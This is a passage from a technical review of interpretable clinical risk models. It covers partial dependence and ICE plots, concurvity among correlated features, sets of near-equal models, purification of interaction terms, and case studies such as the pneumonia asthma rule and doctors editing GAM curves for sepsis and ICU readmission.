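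Training starts with a black-box model, usually boosted trees. For each feature whose ICE curves vary widely, the algorithm grows a small decision tree that divides the data into regions where the curves are more alike. It keeps only the trees that noticeably improve an additive approximation of the black box, then fits one curve per region to the original data. By default, each tree has at most two levels of conditions, so each feature has at most four curves.

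On 24 real datasets, CALMs were never clearly less accurate than an explainable boosting machine (EBM) without interaction terms, and were clearly more accurate on 11. An EBM with interaction terms beat them on 11 datasets and lost on one. CALMs were easier to inspect because they added about eight curves to a plain GAM, while the EBM with interaction terms added 14 or 15 surfaces. When 25 people answered questions about how the hour affects predictions, they got 54% right with CALM plots and 34% with a GA2M's curve and heat maps. Everyone saw the two formats in the same order, so practice may have affected the result.

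Unlike ordinary risk curves, these curves can omit part of a feature's effect, because a feature with its own curve can also determine which curve applies to another feature. In the bicycle model, the temperature curve changes at 6:30 am, so moving the hour past that point adds between 36 and 334 rentals that do not appear in the hour's own curve. A dotted line marks each of these jumps, and a model with many of them is hard to read.

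The conditions also vary somewhat between fits. Across five refits on overlapping data, the decision whether to divide a feature's curve was the same every time for 77% of features, and the full set of features in its conditions was the same for 71%. By default, the search for regions uses the same ICE calculations as a PDP, so impossible patients can influence it. *Interpretability-by-Design* recommends an ALE-based method when features are strongly correlated.

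### Ranges with few patients

Every point on a PDP averages predictions for all the patients, even if only one of them has the plotted value, so the line looks equally reliable everywhere. Wright and colleagues trained a random forest on 80% of their 270 patients and used the remaining 54 to draw the age curve. Predicted risk fell between ages 30 and 43 and rose fastest between 52 and 60. They distrust the early fall because the data contained few patients under 40, and those few had more heart disease than young people in general. They also consider the curve unreliable above 70.

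A histogram under the curve shows how many patients have each value of the feature. *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models* (Zhao and Hastie, 2019) puts a dot on each ICE curve at the actual value, which also shows how much of the curve is hypothetical. But a histogram of one feature cannot show which combinations of values are missing. A dataset may include plenty of 70-year-olds but none who reached a very high heart rate on an exercise test, and the PDP for age will still average over such heart rates at 70. Scatter plots of pairs of features would reveal the gap, but the 13 features in the heart disease data form 78 pairs.

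Many PDPs have no uncertainty band. Adding one by resampling the patients in the average while keeping the model fixed makes the curve look too precise, because this measures only a small part of the uncertainty. In one experiment by Heiß and colleagues, refitting well-tuned boosted trees to new data accounted for 96% of the variance in a PDP. For a centred curve without interactions, resampling alone would give a band of zero width, even at ages where there are no patients.

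Refitting the model to many samples of the data gives a better band but takes much more computation. Like the error bars on an EBM's curves, this band misses errors that every fit shares. In the experiment with correlated features, such errors accounted for almost all of the boosted trees' PDP error, so the refitted curves would be very similar but still wrong.

Heiß and colleagues also compared plots computed from training data with plots computed from held-out data. Using the training data caused no noticeable bias, and the larger sample often made the plot more accurate. Averaging the curves from five cross-validation fits reduced the variance from 0.086 to 0.046 for overfitted trees, but only from 0.022 to 0.019 for well-tuned ones.

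### Reading a curve as a treatment effect

A doctor who sees predicted risk fall as haemoglobin rises might conclude that raising haemoglobin would help. Zhao and Hastie show when that conclusion would be valid. The PDP formula is the same as the back-door adjustment, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced to estimate the effect of an intervention from observational data. A PDP therefore shows the average effect of setting a feature to each value if the model is accurate and its other features meet two conditions:

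- None of them is a consequence of the plotted feature.
- Together they block every back-door path between the feature and the outcome. A back-door path is a chain of causal links, followed in either direction, that includes an arrow pointing into the plotted feature.

Most back-door paths run through a common cause, such as severe illness that leads to both treatment and death. Including the common cause in the model blocks the path. But a path through a common effect of two variables is harmless until the model includes that effect or one of its consequences, so adding features can make the causal reading worse.

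Zhao (2024), in *Causal Perspectives*, a talk on Apley's method, also requires overlap, which means that patients with any given set of other features must have some chance of having each value of the plotted feature. Haemoglobin does not meet this requirement if the model also includes haematocrit.

Clinical data rarely meet all these conditions. Records often include consequences of the feature being plotted. Suppose a drug lowers the log-odds of a stroke by 1, entirely by reducing blood pressure. In a model that also includes blood pressure, the drug's PDP would be flat, because the model compares patients with the same blood pressure. Records also tend to omit some of the reasons for treatment decisions. Doctors treat sicker patients more intensively, so a model without data on severity may associate the treatment with harm. In the pneumonia data, by contrast, extra care made asthma look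 protective.

Zhao and Hastie give an example in which a feature's direct effect differs from its total effect. Across 506 areas of Boston, average house prices rise with distance from the main employment centres, but the ICE curves of a random forest fall. Zhao and Hastie suggest that central areas are cheaper because of problems such as crime. When crime and the other features stay fixed, buyers seem willing to pay more to live close to work. The ICE curves show the effect of distance alone, whereas the overall trend also includes the other differences that come with moving to another area.

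Switching to ALE changes the causal question, but answering it still requires assumptions. For a yes-or-no feature, Zhao shows that ALE matches the formula for a natural direct effect, the effect of changing the feature while the others stay as they would have been without the change. Interpreting ALE as this effect requires, among other things, that the feature and the other features have no unmeasured common causes.

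A causal diagram drawn with medical experts can show which features to include, but the data usually cannot confirm that the diagram is right. Zhao and Hastie recommend using PDPs to suggest causal hypotheses and testing them with a randomised trial or a carefully designed observational study.

### What a flat curve means

A flat PDP is weak evidence that a black-box model ignores a feature. In the x₁ × x₂ example, x₁ has a flat curve but determines the size of every prediction. Averaging can also hide an effect that applies to few patients. If a drug raises the log-odds by 3 in the 2% of patients with a rare condition and has no effect in the rest, its PDP rises by only 0.06.

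*Interpretability-by-Design* uses a measure that can detect both cases. It centres each ICE curve at zero and calculates the typical distance of the curves from their average. In the x₁ × x₂ example, if x₁ has mean 0 and variance 1, this distance is 1 even though the PDP is flat. If the model ignores a feature, the distance is zero. Like the ICE curves, the measure depends partly on predictions for impossible patients.

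Shuffling a feature's values to test its importance also creates impossible combinations of values, so *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* argues that a reliable measure requires fitting at least one more model. But a model refitted without haemoglobin can use haematocrit instead. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) notes that existing measures often give drastically different results when features are highly correlated, and bases its own measure on ALE.

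A feature may matter to patients' health even when a flat curve correctly shows that the model does not use it. Model B's curve for haemoglobin is flat because haematocrit already provides the same information. A doctor would be wrong to conclude from the plot that anaemia is harmless.

### What additive models avoid

An additive model without interaction terms avoids several of these problems. Its ICE curves for each feature are parallel on the log-odds scale, so averaging them cannot conceal opposite effects. The plot has the same shape whichever patients the software averages over, so including impossible patients cannot distort it. If the curve is exactly flat, the feature adds nothing to any patient's score. These guarantees don't hold for features with interaction terms in a GA2M, so readers need its heat maps as well.

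The model itself can still average out an interaction in the data. In an artificial test from *Interpretability-by-Design*, one feature's effect was positive or negative depending on another feature. The GAM's curve for that feature was nearly flat, and the model explained only 53% of the variance, compared with 97% for a GA2M. Comparing the GAM's accuracy with that of a more flexible model can reveal this problem, but ICE curves would not, because a GAM's ICE curves are always parallel.

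Sparse data and confounding affect additive models as much as they affect black boxes. A risk curve above age 95 still depends on the few patients that old, and a treatment's curve still reflects which patients received it. Correlated features still cause problems, but during fitting rather than plotting. Models A and B are both additive, and the invented data give no reason to prefer one to the other.

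## Why equally accurate models give different contributions

An additive model's curves describe its calculations exactly, but another model with different curves may predict just as well. When two features carry the same information, the data determine the pair's total contribution but not how to divide it between them. Interaction terms add another ambiguity, because the same effect can appear in a feature's own curve or in an interaction surface.

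### Two measurements that are always equal

Suppose two instruments give the same reading for every patient, so x₁ = x₂, and each extra unit raises the log-odds by 1. All four scores in this table make identical predictions:

| Score | Slope for x₁ | Slope for x₂ | Sum of squared slopes | Sum of absolute slopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (x₁ + x₂)/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
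| 3x₁ − 2x₂ | 3 | −2 | 13 | 5 |

More data would not help to choose between them, so the fitting method determines the choice. A penalty on squared slopes favours the even split. A penalty on absolute slopes rules out the last score but is the same for the other three. An EBM, which updates one feature at a time in small steps, ends up close to an even split.

Ordinary boosted trees choose the best feature at each split, which can divide credit unevenly between correlated features. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) describes how the first tree to use one of two correlated features removes part of their shared signal from the residuals. Changing the random seed, learning rate or tree depth can then swap the two features in an importance ranking with hardly any change in accuracy.

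Two clinical measurements are rarely identical, but highly correlated ones have nearly the same effect. Suppose x₁ and x₂ each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.99. Raising the coefficient of x₁ by 1 and lowering that of x₂ by 1 changes the score by x₁ − x₂, which has a variance of only 2(1 − 0.99) = 0.02. The typical patient's log-odds change by about 0.14, which is easy to miss in a small dataset.

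Correlated contributions can also be large and opposite. Suppose two groups both track the same quantity x, which has a variance of 1, and the model gives them contributions of +2x and −1.5x. These sum to 0.5x. Their norms are 2 and 1.5, so both groups would rank above an unrelated group with a norm of 1. Yet removing both would change the scores less than removing the unrelated group. A warning sign is that the variances of the two contributions add up to 6.25, while the variance of their sum is 0.25.

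### Measuring concurvity

Statisticians call this problem concurvity. In the definition used by Siems, Ripken and colleagues (2023), in *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, it is perfect when some set of curves, not all zero, adds up to zero for every patient:

c₀ + g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + … + gₘ(xₘ) = 0

Adding these curves to a fitted model changes its plots but none of its predictions. Low correlations between the raw features don't rule out such curves. For example, if body temperatures are spread symmetrically around 37°C, temperature is uncorrelated with its distance from 37°C, but a V-shaped temperature curve reproduces that distance exactly.

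Pfeuffer, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks*, derive a limit on the damage when concurvity is not perfect. For a score made of two parts, and assuming that the true relationship is additive,

error in either contribution ≤ error in the prediction / (1 − ρ²)

Both errors are mean squares, and the prediction error excludes noise that no model could predict. Here ρ is the highest correlation between any function of one part's features and any function of the other's. The multiplier is 1.3 when ρ is 0.5, 5.3 when it is 0.9 and 50 when it is 0.99. If the features are normally distributed, the earlier example with a correlation of 0.99 comes close to this limit, because the squared change in each contribution was 1, or 50 times the squared change in the score.

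Siems and colleagues measure concurvity in a fitted model by averaging the absolute correlation between every pair of contributions. The average ranges from 0 to 1, but it can be low even when concurvity is perfect. Suppose a model has ten contributions, of which nine are independent with equal variances and the tenth is their sum. Each of the nine has a correlation of 1/3 with the tenth, but the average over all 45 pairs is only 0.07. Wood's GAM software includes other concurvity measures, but in 2023 Siems and colleagues knew of none in software for neural additive models.

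### Penalising correlated contributions

The same paper proposes adding this average correlation, multiplied by a chosen strength λ, to the quantity that training minimises. The researchers first tried this penalty on artificial data in which the outcome equalled x₁ and x₂ was irrelevant, training from 40 random starting points. When x₁ and x₂ were identical, models without the penalty used both, while penalised models used one or the other. At a correlation of 0.9, the penalised models were more likely to choose x₁, the correct feature.

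On California house prices, the penalty cut the measured concurvity from about 0.2 to 0.05 but raised the prediction error by about 10%. It also made the contributions of the number of households and the population small, whereas their curves had largely cancelled each other out without it. Feature importances varied less between 60 random starts with the penalty, but those of strongly correlated pairs, such as latitude and longitude, fell into two clusters because the model used different features in different runs. Any one penalised model therefore looks clear, but another run might attribute the effect to the other feature.

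The penalty can also move a model's contributions away from the correct ones. If risk is x₁ + x₂ and the features have a correlation of 0.8, the correct contributions also have a correlation of 0.8. Pfeuffer and colleagues show that removing the correlation changes the quantity being estimated. In a model that combines brain scans with age, doing so would remove every part of the scan's contribution that age can predict, including age-related brain changes that may raise the risk of disease.

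Uncorrelated contributions may still depend on each other. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, applied the penalty to two features with a correlation of 0.9 and a true interaction. Strengthening the penalty reduced the correlation between the features' contributions, but a nonlinear relationship remained.

### Nine algorithms on ten datasets

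*How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2021) was the first systematic comparison of what different GAM algorithms lead readers to believe. Earlier comparisons had focused on accuracy. The paper tested nine algorithms on ten datasets of 457 to 284,807 records. Six were medical, covering breast cancer, heart disease, pneumonia and hospital or intensive-care deaths.

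The best algorithms were almost equally accurate, with average AUROCs of 0.866 for EBMs and single-split boosted trees, 0.865 for splines, and 0.864 for the fused lasso, which favours flat curves with few jumps. But their curves could differ greatly. In COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending among 6,172 defendants in Florida, splines (AUROC 0.743) showed a strong effect of race, while a greedy EBM (AUROC 0.745), which always adds the next tree to the most useful feature, showed almost none.

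Chang and colleagues measured how widely a model spreads its predictions over the features. They removed all its curves, put them back one at a time, starting with the most useful, and calculated the area under the plot of the remaining error. An area near 0 means that a few curves account for nearly all of the reduction in error, and one near 50 means that the reduction is spread evenly across the curves. EBMs averaged 20.4 and greedy EBMs 16.2.

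They then checked whether the sparser models were worse for small groups, using COMPAS and Adult, a census dataset for predicting high incomes. The table shows the change in prediction error (cross-entropy) relative to a standard EBM.

| Dataset and group | People | Greedy EBM | EBM without race |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, everyone | 6,172 | +0.5% | +0.1% |
| COMPAS, White | 2,103 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
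| COMPAS, Asian | 31 | +6.5% | +6.1% |
| COMPAS, Native American | 11 | −2.3% | +1.4% |
| Adult, everyone | 32,561 | +5.3% | +0.2% |
| Adult, White | 27,816 | +5.2% | 0.0% |
| Adult, American Indian or Eskimo | 311 | +7.1% | +5.6% |
| Adult, other | 271 | +19.1% | +1.0% |

The last column is the clearer test, because removing race barely affects overall accuracy. In both datasets, the small groups in the table lose more than White people do, since a feature that matters to few people has little influence on the average error. Chang and colleagues point out that the same could happen to patients with a rare disease, but neither dataset is medical. The COMPAS figures are also very uncertain, because with 15% of the records held out for testing, a typical test set would contain about five Asian defendants and one or two Native Americans.

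A model that uses more features is more likely to reveal a bias, but it may not assign each feature the correct contribution. When race shares a signal with other features, an EBM attributes part of that signal to race, whatever its cause.

The researchers also generated outcomes from known curves and checked which algorithms recovered those curves. Each algorithm did best on curves produced by its own method. EBMs drew a jump in risk at a systolic blood pressure of 225 even when the true curve was a smooth spline. The researchers scored each algorithm from 0 to 100 on its worst result across five kinds of true curve. The fused lasso averaged 54, single-split boosted trees 52, EBMs 38, splines 35 and greedy EBMs 23.

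Chang and colleagues recommend tree-based GAMs overall. They rank models partly by counting it as an advantage to use many features, which is more suitable for finding hidden bias than for designing a short clinical score.

### Sets of near-equal models

Researchers can study all the models that are almost as accurate as the best one, called a Rashomon set, instead of relying on a single model. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) attributes the large number of good models to noise in the data. Clinical outcomes are usually noisy, because patients with the same measurements often fare differently.

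Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models*, found a way to approximate this set for GAMs. Once the bins of every curve are fixed, the model is a logistic regression with one weight per bin. Let w be the list of weights, w* the best list and L* its loss, including penalties. Near the best model the loss is roughly quadratic, so the models with a loss of at most θ satisfy

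½ (w − w*)ᵀ H (w − w*) ≤ θ − L*

where H contains the second derivatives of the loss. This region is an ellipsoid, and the researchers adjust its shape so that it covers as much of the true set as possible. It is long in directions where the weights can change with little effect on the loss, such as moving credit between correlated features.

The ellipsoid gives the smallest and largest importance a feature has in any good model. On a diabetes dataset, where good models were those with losses up to 1% above the minimum, glucose was important even in the model that relied on it least. The set included both a model whose blood pressure curve jumped at about 60 and one whose curve fell steadily. These results depend on the 1% limit, which the user chooses.

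The method can also test whether a strange feature of a curve is stable. In intensive-care data from MIMIC-II, the risk curve for the PF ratio, a measure of how well the lungs move oxygen into the blood, dropped sharply near 330. Among 10,000 models sampled from the set, 7,012 jumped downward there, and some of the others jumped upward. Zhong and colleagues explain that the bin contained only about 0.01% of the patients. Chang and colleagues had found a drop at 332 in the same data and traced it to a whole group of patients whose missing values had been replaced by the average. That explanation does not fit such a small bin, so the two papers may describe different parts of the curve.

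*CASHomon Sets* (2026) extends the idea by building sets of nearly equally accurate models across several model classes and their settings, and measures how widely the predictions in a set vary. These models can differ in the risk they predict for a patient as well as in the contributions behind it. The scores for two identical instruments, by contrast, predict the same risk and differ only in how they divide it into contributions.

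Error bars from refitting an EBM miss much of this uncertainty, because every refit tends to split credit evenly. Fang and colleagues' confidence intervals assume that the features have a joint density, so they don't apply when one feature is an exact function of another.

*The Quadrilateral Loss* (Di Cecco, 2026) found that several ways of fitting additive models produced largely the same curves where data were plentiful, except for correlated features. On two small clinical datasets, with 768 and 303 patients, the additive methods differed less in error than the results varied between random seeds. One method ranked last on the larger dataset after three seeds and first after ten, so accuracy gave no good reason to choose one set of curves over another.

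Even a measurable difference in accuracy can be too small to identify the right feature. Zhang, Martinelli and John generated an outcome that depended directly on a feature x₅, which was roughly the square of another feature, x₃. Replacing x₅ with x₃ raised the error only from 0.528 to 0.539. They recommend showing experts several good models, because experts may be able to use medical knowledge to choose between explanations when the data are not enough.

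### Main effects and interaction terms

Two GA2Ms can make identical predictions but divide an effect differently between the features' own curves and their interaction surface. Suppose two drugs raise the log-odds of bleeding by 2 when a patient takes both, but neither has an effect alone. One version has flat curves for both drugs and a surface that adds 2 for patients taking both. Another adds 2 for each drug and has a surface that subtracts 2 for patients taking at least one. A reader of the first version would conclude that neither drug matters alone, while a reader of the second would conclude that each is dangerous and that their effects partly cancel out when taken together.

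Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, remove this ambiguity by moving as much as possible from the surface into the single-feature curves. In a purified surface, every row and column averages to zero over the patients. This way of splitting a function into an average, single-feature effects and interactions is generally called functional ANOVA.

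Starting from the first version, and assuming that each of the four combinations is equally common, the surface changes like this:

| | Start: no drug B | Start: drug B | Step 1: no drug B | Step 1: drug B | Step 2: no drug B | Step 2: drug B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No drug A** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| **Drug A** | 0 | 2 | −1 | +1 | −0.5 | +0.5 |

1. The row averages are 0 and 1. Subtract them from the surface and add them to drug A's curve.
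2. The column averages are now −0.5 and +0.5. Subtract these too, and add them to drug B's curve.
3. Drug A's curve averages 0.5. Move that amount to the intercept, which leaves −0.5 for patients not taking the drug and +0.5 for those taking it.

For a patient taking both drugs, the intercept, the two curves and the surface each add 0.5, which gives the original 2. For a patient taking only drug A, they sum to 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. Purifying the second version of the model gives the same terms.

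The purified terms depend on which patients the averages include. If only 10% of patients took drug B, regardless of whether they took drug A, the gap in drug A's curve would shrink from 1 to 0.2. If 90% took it, the gap would be 1.8. Two hospitals could therefore purify the same model and get different curves, each correct for that hospital's patients.

When features are correlated, correcting the columns can undo the correction to the rows, so the algorithm repeats both steps. Lengerich and colleagues prove that the amount left to move at least halves with each pass. The user must also choose how to weight the combinations of feature values. Weighting them by their frequency in the data gives rare combinations little influence, while weighting every cell equally counts combinations that may not occur in real patients.

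In a GA2M of intensive-care deaths, purification barely changed the curve for age but noticeably changed the curve for blood urea nitrogen, a feature with many interactions. The shape of the blood urea nitrogen curve near a value of 50 also depended on the weighting. Some purified curves were more jagged than the originals because purification moved noise into them from the interaction surfaces.

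Purification does not solve concurvity. If every patient took either both drugs or neither, two of the four cells would be empty. The effect of 2 could then come from drug A, drug B or their combination, and no averaging rule could determine which from the data.

### When grouping helps

Reporting contributions by group solves the problem when the correlated features are in the same group. If the two identical instruments form one group, all four scores in the first table give it the same contribution, x. Merging the groups with contributions of +2x and −1.5x gives 0.5x, with a norm of 0.5. For haemoglobin and haematocrit, a doctor would see the combined contribution of the two blood measurements. The model still could not show which of the two is responsible for it, but that may not matter if a single blood test provides both.

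Grouping does not help when features in different groups are correlated. In the carotid plaque study, the texture families were different summaries of the same pixels, so a change in the image could alter several of them at once. Some features in different groups are nearly copies of each other, such as the average grey level in the first-order group and the joint average in the GLCM texture group. Putting them in separate groups recreates the problem of the two instruments.

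The group penalty in that study also gives no basis for splitting the weight between two groups with identical kernels and equal penalties. The total penalty is the same whether one group gets all the weight or the two share it in any proportion. A slight difference between the groups could then determine which one ranks first.

Pfeuffer and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which one part of a model uses an image and the other uses something calculated from that image, such as the presence of a visible marker. Any function of the marker is also a function of the image, so ρ is 1 and even unlimited data cannot separate the two contributions. Texture families are less extreme, because each keeps only part of the information in the image.

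Larger groups do not necessarily reduce the ambiguity. Adding a feature to a group gives it more functions that can approximate those of the other groups, so ρ between that group and the rest cannot fall. Moving a feature between groups can help, however, when other features duplicate it. For plaque images, it may be better to group features by what they measure, such as brightness or unevenness, than by the formula that produced them. If the resulting contributions are still strongly correlated, a single total for the image is better supported than a ranking of its parts.

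## Finding and removing harmful patterns in medical data

A risk curve may reflect how hospitals treated patients or recorded their measurements rather than how dangerous a condition is. The best-known case is a pneumonia model in which asthma seemed to protect patients from dying. Doctors who notice such a pattern in an additive model can delete or redraw the curve. However, deciding which curves are wrong often takes judgement, and a deleted pattern can remain in the curves of related features.

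### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, the Cost-Effective Health Care project at the University of Pittsburgh aimed to help doctors decide which pneumonia patients they could safely treat at home. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) trained eight kinds of model, including logistic regression, a neural network and a rule learner, to predict death. The data covered 14,199 adults treated in 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988, and about 11% of them died.

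The rule learner produced rules that a doctor could read. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, give the example of a rule that predicts low risk for anyone under 23 whose blood oxygen pressure is above 47.5. Wrongly calling a patient low-risk is worse than wrongly calling one high-risk, so they gave the first error up to 80 times the weight of the second. With a weight of 30, the rules classed 35% of the test patients as low-risk, and 1% of those patients died.

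On one of the project's datasets, the rule learner also found that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana (2017) recalls that the project's doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor but thought the pattern was probably real. They explained that people with asthma pay attention to their breathing and seek help early, and that hospitals probably admitted them at once, sometimes straight to intensive care. This early care was so effective that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

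The explanation is plausible, but it is based on the doctors' judgement, not on measurement. The 46 features describe patients' condition around the time of admission, not their treatment, so the researchers could not compare asthma patients who went to intensive care with those who did not. The project's papers from 1995 and 1997 include asthma as a feature but never mention the rule, so the story relies on later recollection.

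The neural networks were the project's most accurate models, but the team decided not to use them on patients. Caruana and colleagues explain that the team could have fixed the asthma problem, for example by dropping the asthma feature or retraining the network without asthma patients. But nobody could tell what other dangerous patterns the network contained. If pregnant women also received extra care, the network might have rated them as low-risk too. The team chose logistic regression, which had the same asthma problem but let them change the coefficient by hand from negative to zero or positive.

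Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues used the same 14,199 records to train and test their GA2M. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, two patterns the original researchers had missed. Caruana's team suspected that these patients also received earlier and more aggressive care. They recommended checking whether this was true and, if so, removing or editing both curves.

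The chest pain curve may have a different explanation. The matching entry in the 1997 feature list is pleuritic chest pain, a sharp pain when inhaling that pneumonia itself can cause. If this is the same feature, the curve describes a symptom of the current illness, not a history of medical care.

### Good forecasts and bad admission decisions

The pneumonia models estimate the risk of death under the care that patients actually received. Deciding whom to send home requires the risk without that care. In this invented example, the two can rank patients in opposite orders:

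| Group | Deaths per 100 with usual hospital care | Deaths per 100 if sent home |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with asthma | 2 | 15 |
| Patients without asthma | 4 | 5 |

Suppose 100 patients from each group arrive. An insurer using the model to forecast deaths under usual care would correctly expect six in total. A hospital with only 100 beds might use the same model to send home the patients with asthma, because their predicted risk is lower. Fifteen of them would die, as would four of the admitted patients, for a total of 19 deaths. Sending the other group home instead would lead to seven. The forecast is correct only while patients receive usual care, and a hospital that acts on the predictions changes that care.

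Testing the model on held-out patients would not reveal the danger, because those patients received the same care as the training patients. The asthma pattern holds for them too, so including it improves the measured accuracy.

The project's researchers knew about this gap. Cooper and colleagues stated the assumption that patients with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home, and Ambrosino and colleagues listed it as a limitation. Simpler tools also depend on this assumption. *A Prediction Rule to Identify Low-Risk Patients with Community-Acquired Pneumonia* (Fine, Auble and colleagues, 1997) derived a five-class risk rule from 14,199 inpatients.

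A later dataset of 2,287 people included patients treated at home. Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005) used it in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* to predict death, severe complications and certain emergency admissions to intensive care. Their neural network recommended home treatment for 394 of the 686 test patients, and five of these (1.3%) had one of these outcomes. Of the 280 patients whom doctors had actually treated at home, five (1.8%) did. The network's rate is slightly lower, but 132 of its 394 patients had been treated in hospital, and nobody knows how they would have fared at home.

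The assumption may still be reasonable for patients at very low risk. The 2005 paper cites a controlled trial of 1,743 pneumonia patients in which doctors who saw a model's mortality predictions used fewer hospital resources without harming patients.

### Values stored as zero

The curves also revealed oddities in how the pneumonia database stored measurements. The heart-rate curve showed high risk at 10–30 and 125–200 beats per minute but was nearly flat from 40 to 120, where the data contained no heart rates. Caruana and colleagues found that 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of zero.

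The reason, according to a table note in the 1997 paper, is that the database used zero both for normal values and for values missing from a patient's medical record. It counted heart rates up to 124 as normal, although it must have stored some very low rates, since the curve shows their risk.

This makes some curves easy to misread. Most patients also had a zero for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function, and the model gave them a low risk. Caruana and colleagues suggest that doctors did not order the test for patients who looked healthy. But the zeros also included normal results, so the low risk may partly reflect healthy kidneys, and the data are not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

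The coding can also cause errors at any hospital that adopts the model. If the hospital's software enters a real heart rate of 80, the model uses the curve's height at 80, where it had no training patients, instead of the height at zero, where it had thousands.

The jumps in the age curve at 67 and 86 are harder to explain. In his slides *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana warns that jumps at round numbers almost always come from human behaviour or policy. Neither age is round, although 67 is close to retirement age. He also recommends comparing curves from different years, which would show whether a jump is stable. A jump caused by insurance rules could be real in the data but disappear when the rules change.

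### What an edit does

Suppose one pneumonia patient in ten has asthma, and the asthma curve contributes −0.45 to the log-odds for patients with asthma and +0.05 for everyone else. The table shows how two edits would change the predicted risk for two patients who both start at 10%.

| Version of the asthma curve | Patient with asthma | Patient without asthma |
|---|---|---|
| Original (−0.45 and +0.05) | 10% | 10% |
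| Deleted (0 and 0) | 15% | 9.6% |
| Reversed (+0.45 and −0.05) | 21% | 9.1% |

Deleting the asthma curve leaves the other curves unchanged, which makes an additive model easy to edit. However, asthma then adds nothing to the predicted risk, although the doctors considered it a serious risk. The editor can instead redraw the curve so that asthma raises the predicted risk, but has to decide by how much. That amount has to come from other studies or expert judgement, because the training data show only how asthma patients fared with the care they received.

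Editing a curve can also disturb the model's calibration. If the new curve no longer averages zero, it shifts the average score up or down, and the intercept has to be adjusted. If asthma also appears in an interaction term, deleting its own curve leaves the interaction's effect in place.

### The same pattern in other features

Leaving asthma out of the training data, instead of editing its curve, can let other features take its place. The pneumonia data also include wheezing, chronic lung disease and a count of the patient's existing diseases that includes asthma.

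Suppose asthma lowers the score by 1 and wheezing has no effect of its own. If 60% of wheezing patients have asthma and 5% of other patients do, a model trained without the asthma feature would lower the score for wheezing by about 0.60 − 0.05 = 0.55. The harmful pattern is then harder to recognise, and it also affects wheezing patients who don't have asthma.

Caruana therefore recommends keeping suspect features in the model during training and editing their curves afterwards. In the example, a well-fitted model would assign the whole effect to asthma and none to wheezing, so deleting the asthma curve would remove the effect.

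In a real model, the wheezing curve could keep part of the asthma effect after the edit, because EBMs tend to spread an effect across correlated features. To check for this, an editor can compare the edited model's predictions for patients with and without asthma, then look at the curves for the features on which the two groups differ.

The edit also has to come after training, because deleting the asthma feature and retraining the model can move the pattern into the remaining features. Caruana and colleagues point out that adding or removing features changes the other curves, so every retrained model must be inspected again.

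### Editing a sepsis model

*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presents GAM Changer, a program that lets doctors edit a model's curves on screen without writing code. A physician on the team used it on a boosted-tree GAM for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The data covered 26,564 children at a large hospital, and the model's AUROC was 0.865.

The physician made three edits to the temperature curve, all after discussing them with colleagues on a video call:

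- The risk peaked at about 96°F (35.6°C), which made no physiological sense because a slightly colder child should not be safer. The physician drew a straight line across the peak.
- The risk dipped between 103 and 104°F (39.4–40°C), perhaps because doctors had waited to see whether medicine would bring the fever down. The physician levelled the curve there.
- Between 104 and 105.5°F (40–40.8°C), the curve had several small dips. The physician used a tool that makes a curve rise or stay level throughout a chosen range.

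That last tool uses isotonic regression, which replaces neighbouring values that are in the wrong order with their weighted average. For instance, if a bin of 300 children has a score of 0.6 and the next bin, with 100 children, has 0.4, both get 0.55.

The physician feared that a child whose temperature fell into one of the dips might not trigger an alert and could die. But the model predicted whether a child received treatment for sepsis, although Wang and colleagues describe the curve as the risk of dying from it. A dip may therefore reflect doctors' decisions not to treat, and anyone who smooths it is judging when those doctors should have treated.

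GAM Changer recalculates accuracy after each edit, for all patients or for a subgroup. It also lists the features on which the affected patients differ most from the rest, because an edit for very old patients, for example, will affect more women than men. The tool records each edit with a note of the reason, and users must confirm every edit before saving the model. However, the accuracy figures in the physician's session came from 5,000 training records rather than from new patients. Wang and colleagues planned to adapt the edited model for use in a large hospital.

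### Inspecting 85 functions in Münster

*Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission prediction model* (Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues, 2022) describes a team's inspection of a whole model. The data covered 15,589 intensive care stays at the University Hospital Münster in Germany. After 5.7% of the stays, the patient returned to intensive or intermediate care, or died, within three days. An automatic procedure started with 1,423 features and chose 80 single-feature curves and five two-feature surfaces for an EBM.

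A senior intensive care physician, a senior physician responsible for the department's data and the model's developer went through all 85 functions together. It took them four hours, or about three minutes per function. They had agreed beforehand on four kinds of problem, and a function could have more than one:

| Problem | Functions affected | Reason for removal |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduces unfair differences in care | 0 | 0 |
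| Shows an artefact of how the hospital produced the data | 8 | 6 |
| Contradicts medical knowledge | 13 | 6 |
| Has no clear interpretation | 17 | 10 |

In total, 33 functions had a problem. The team removed 18 of them and kept 15.

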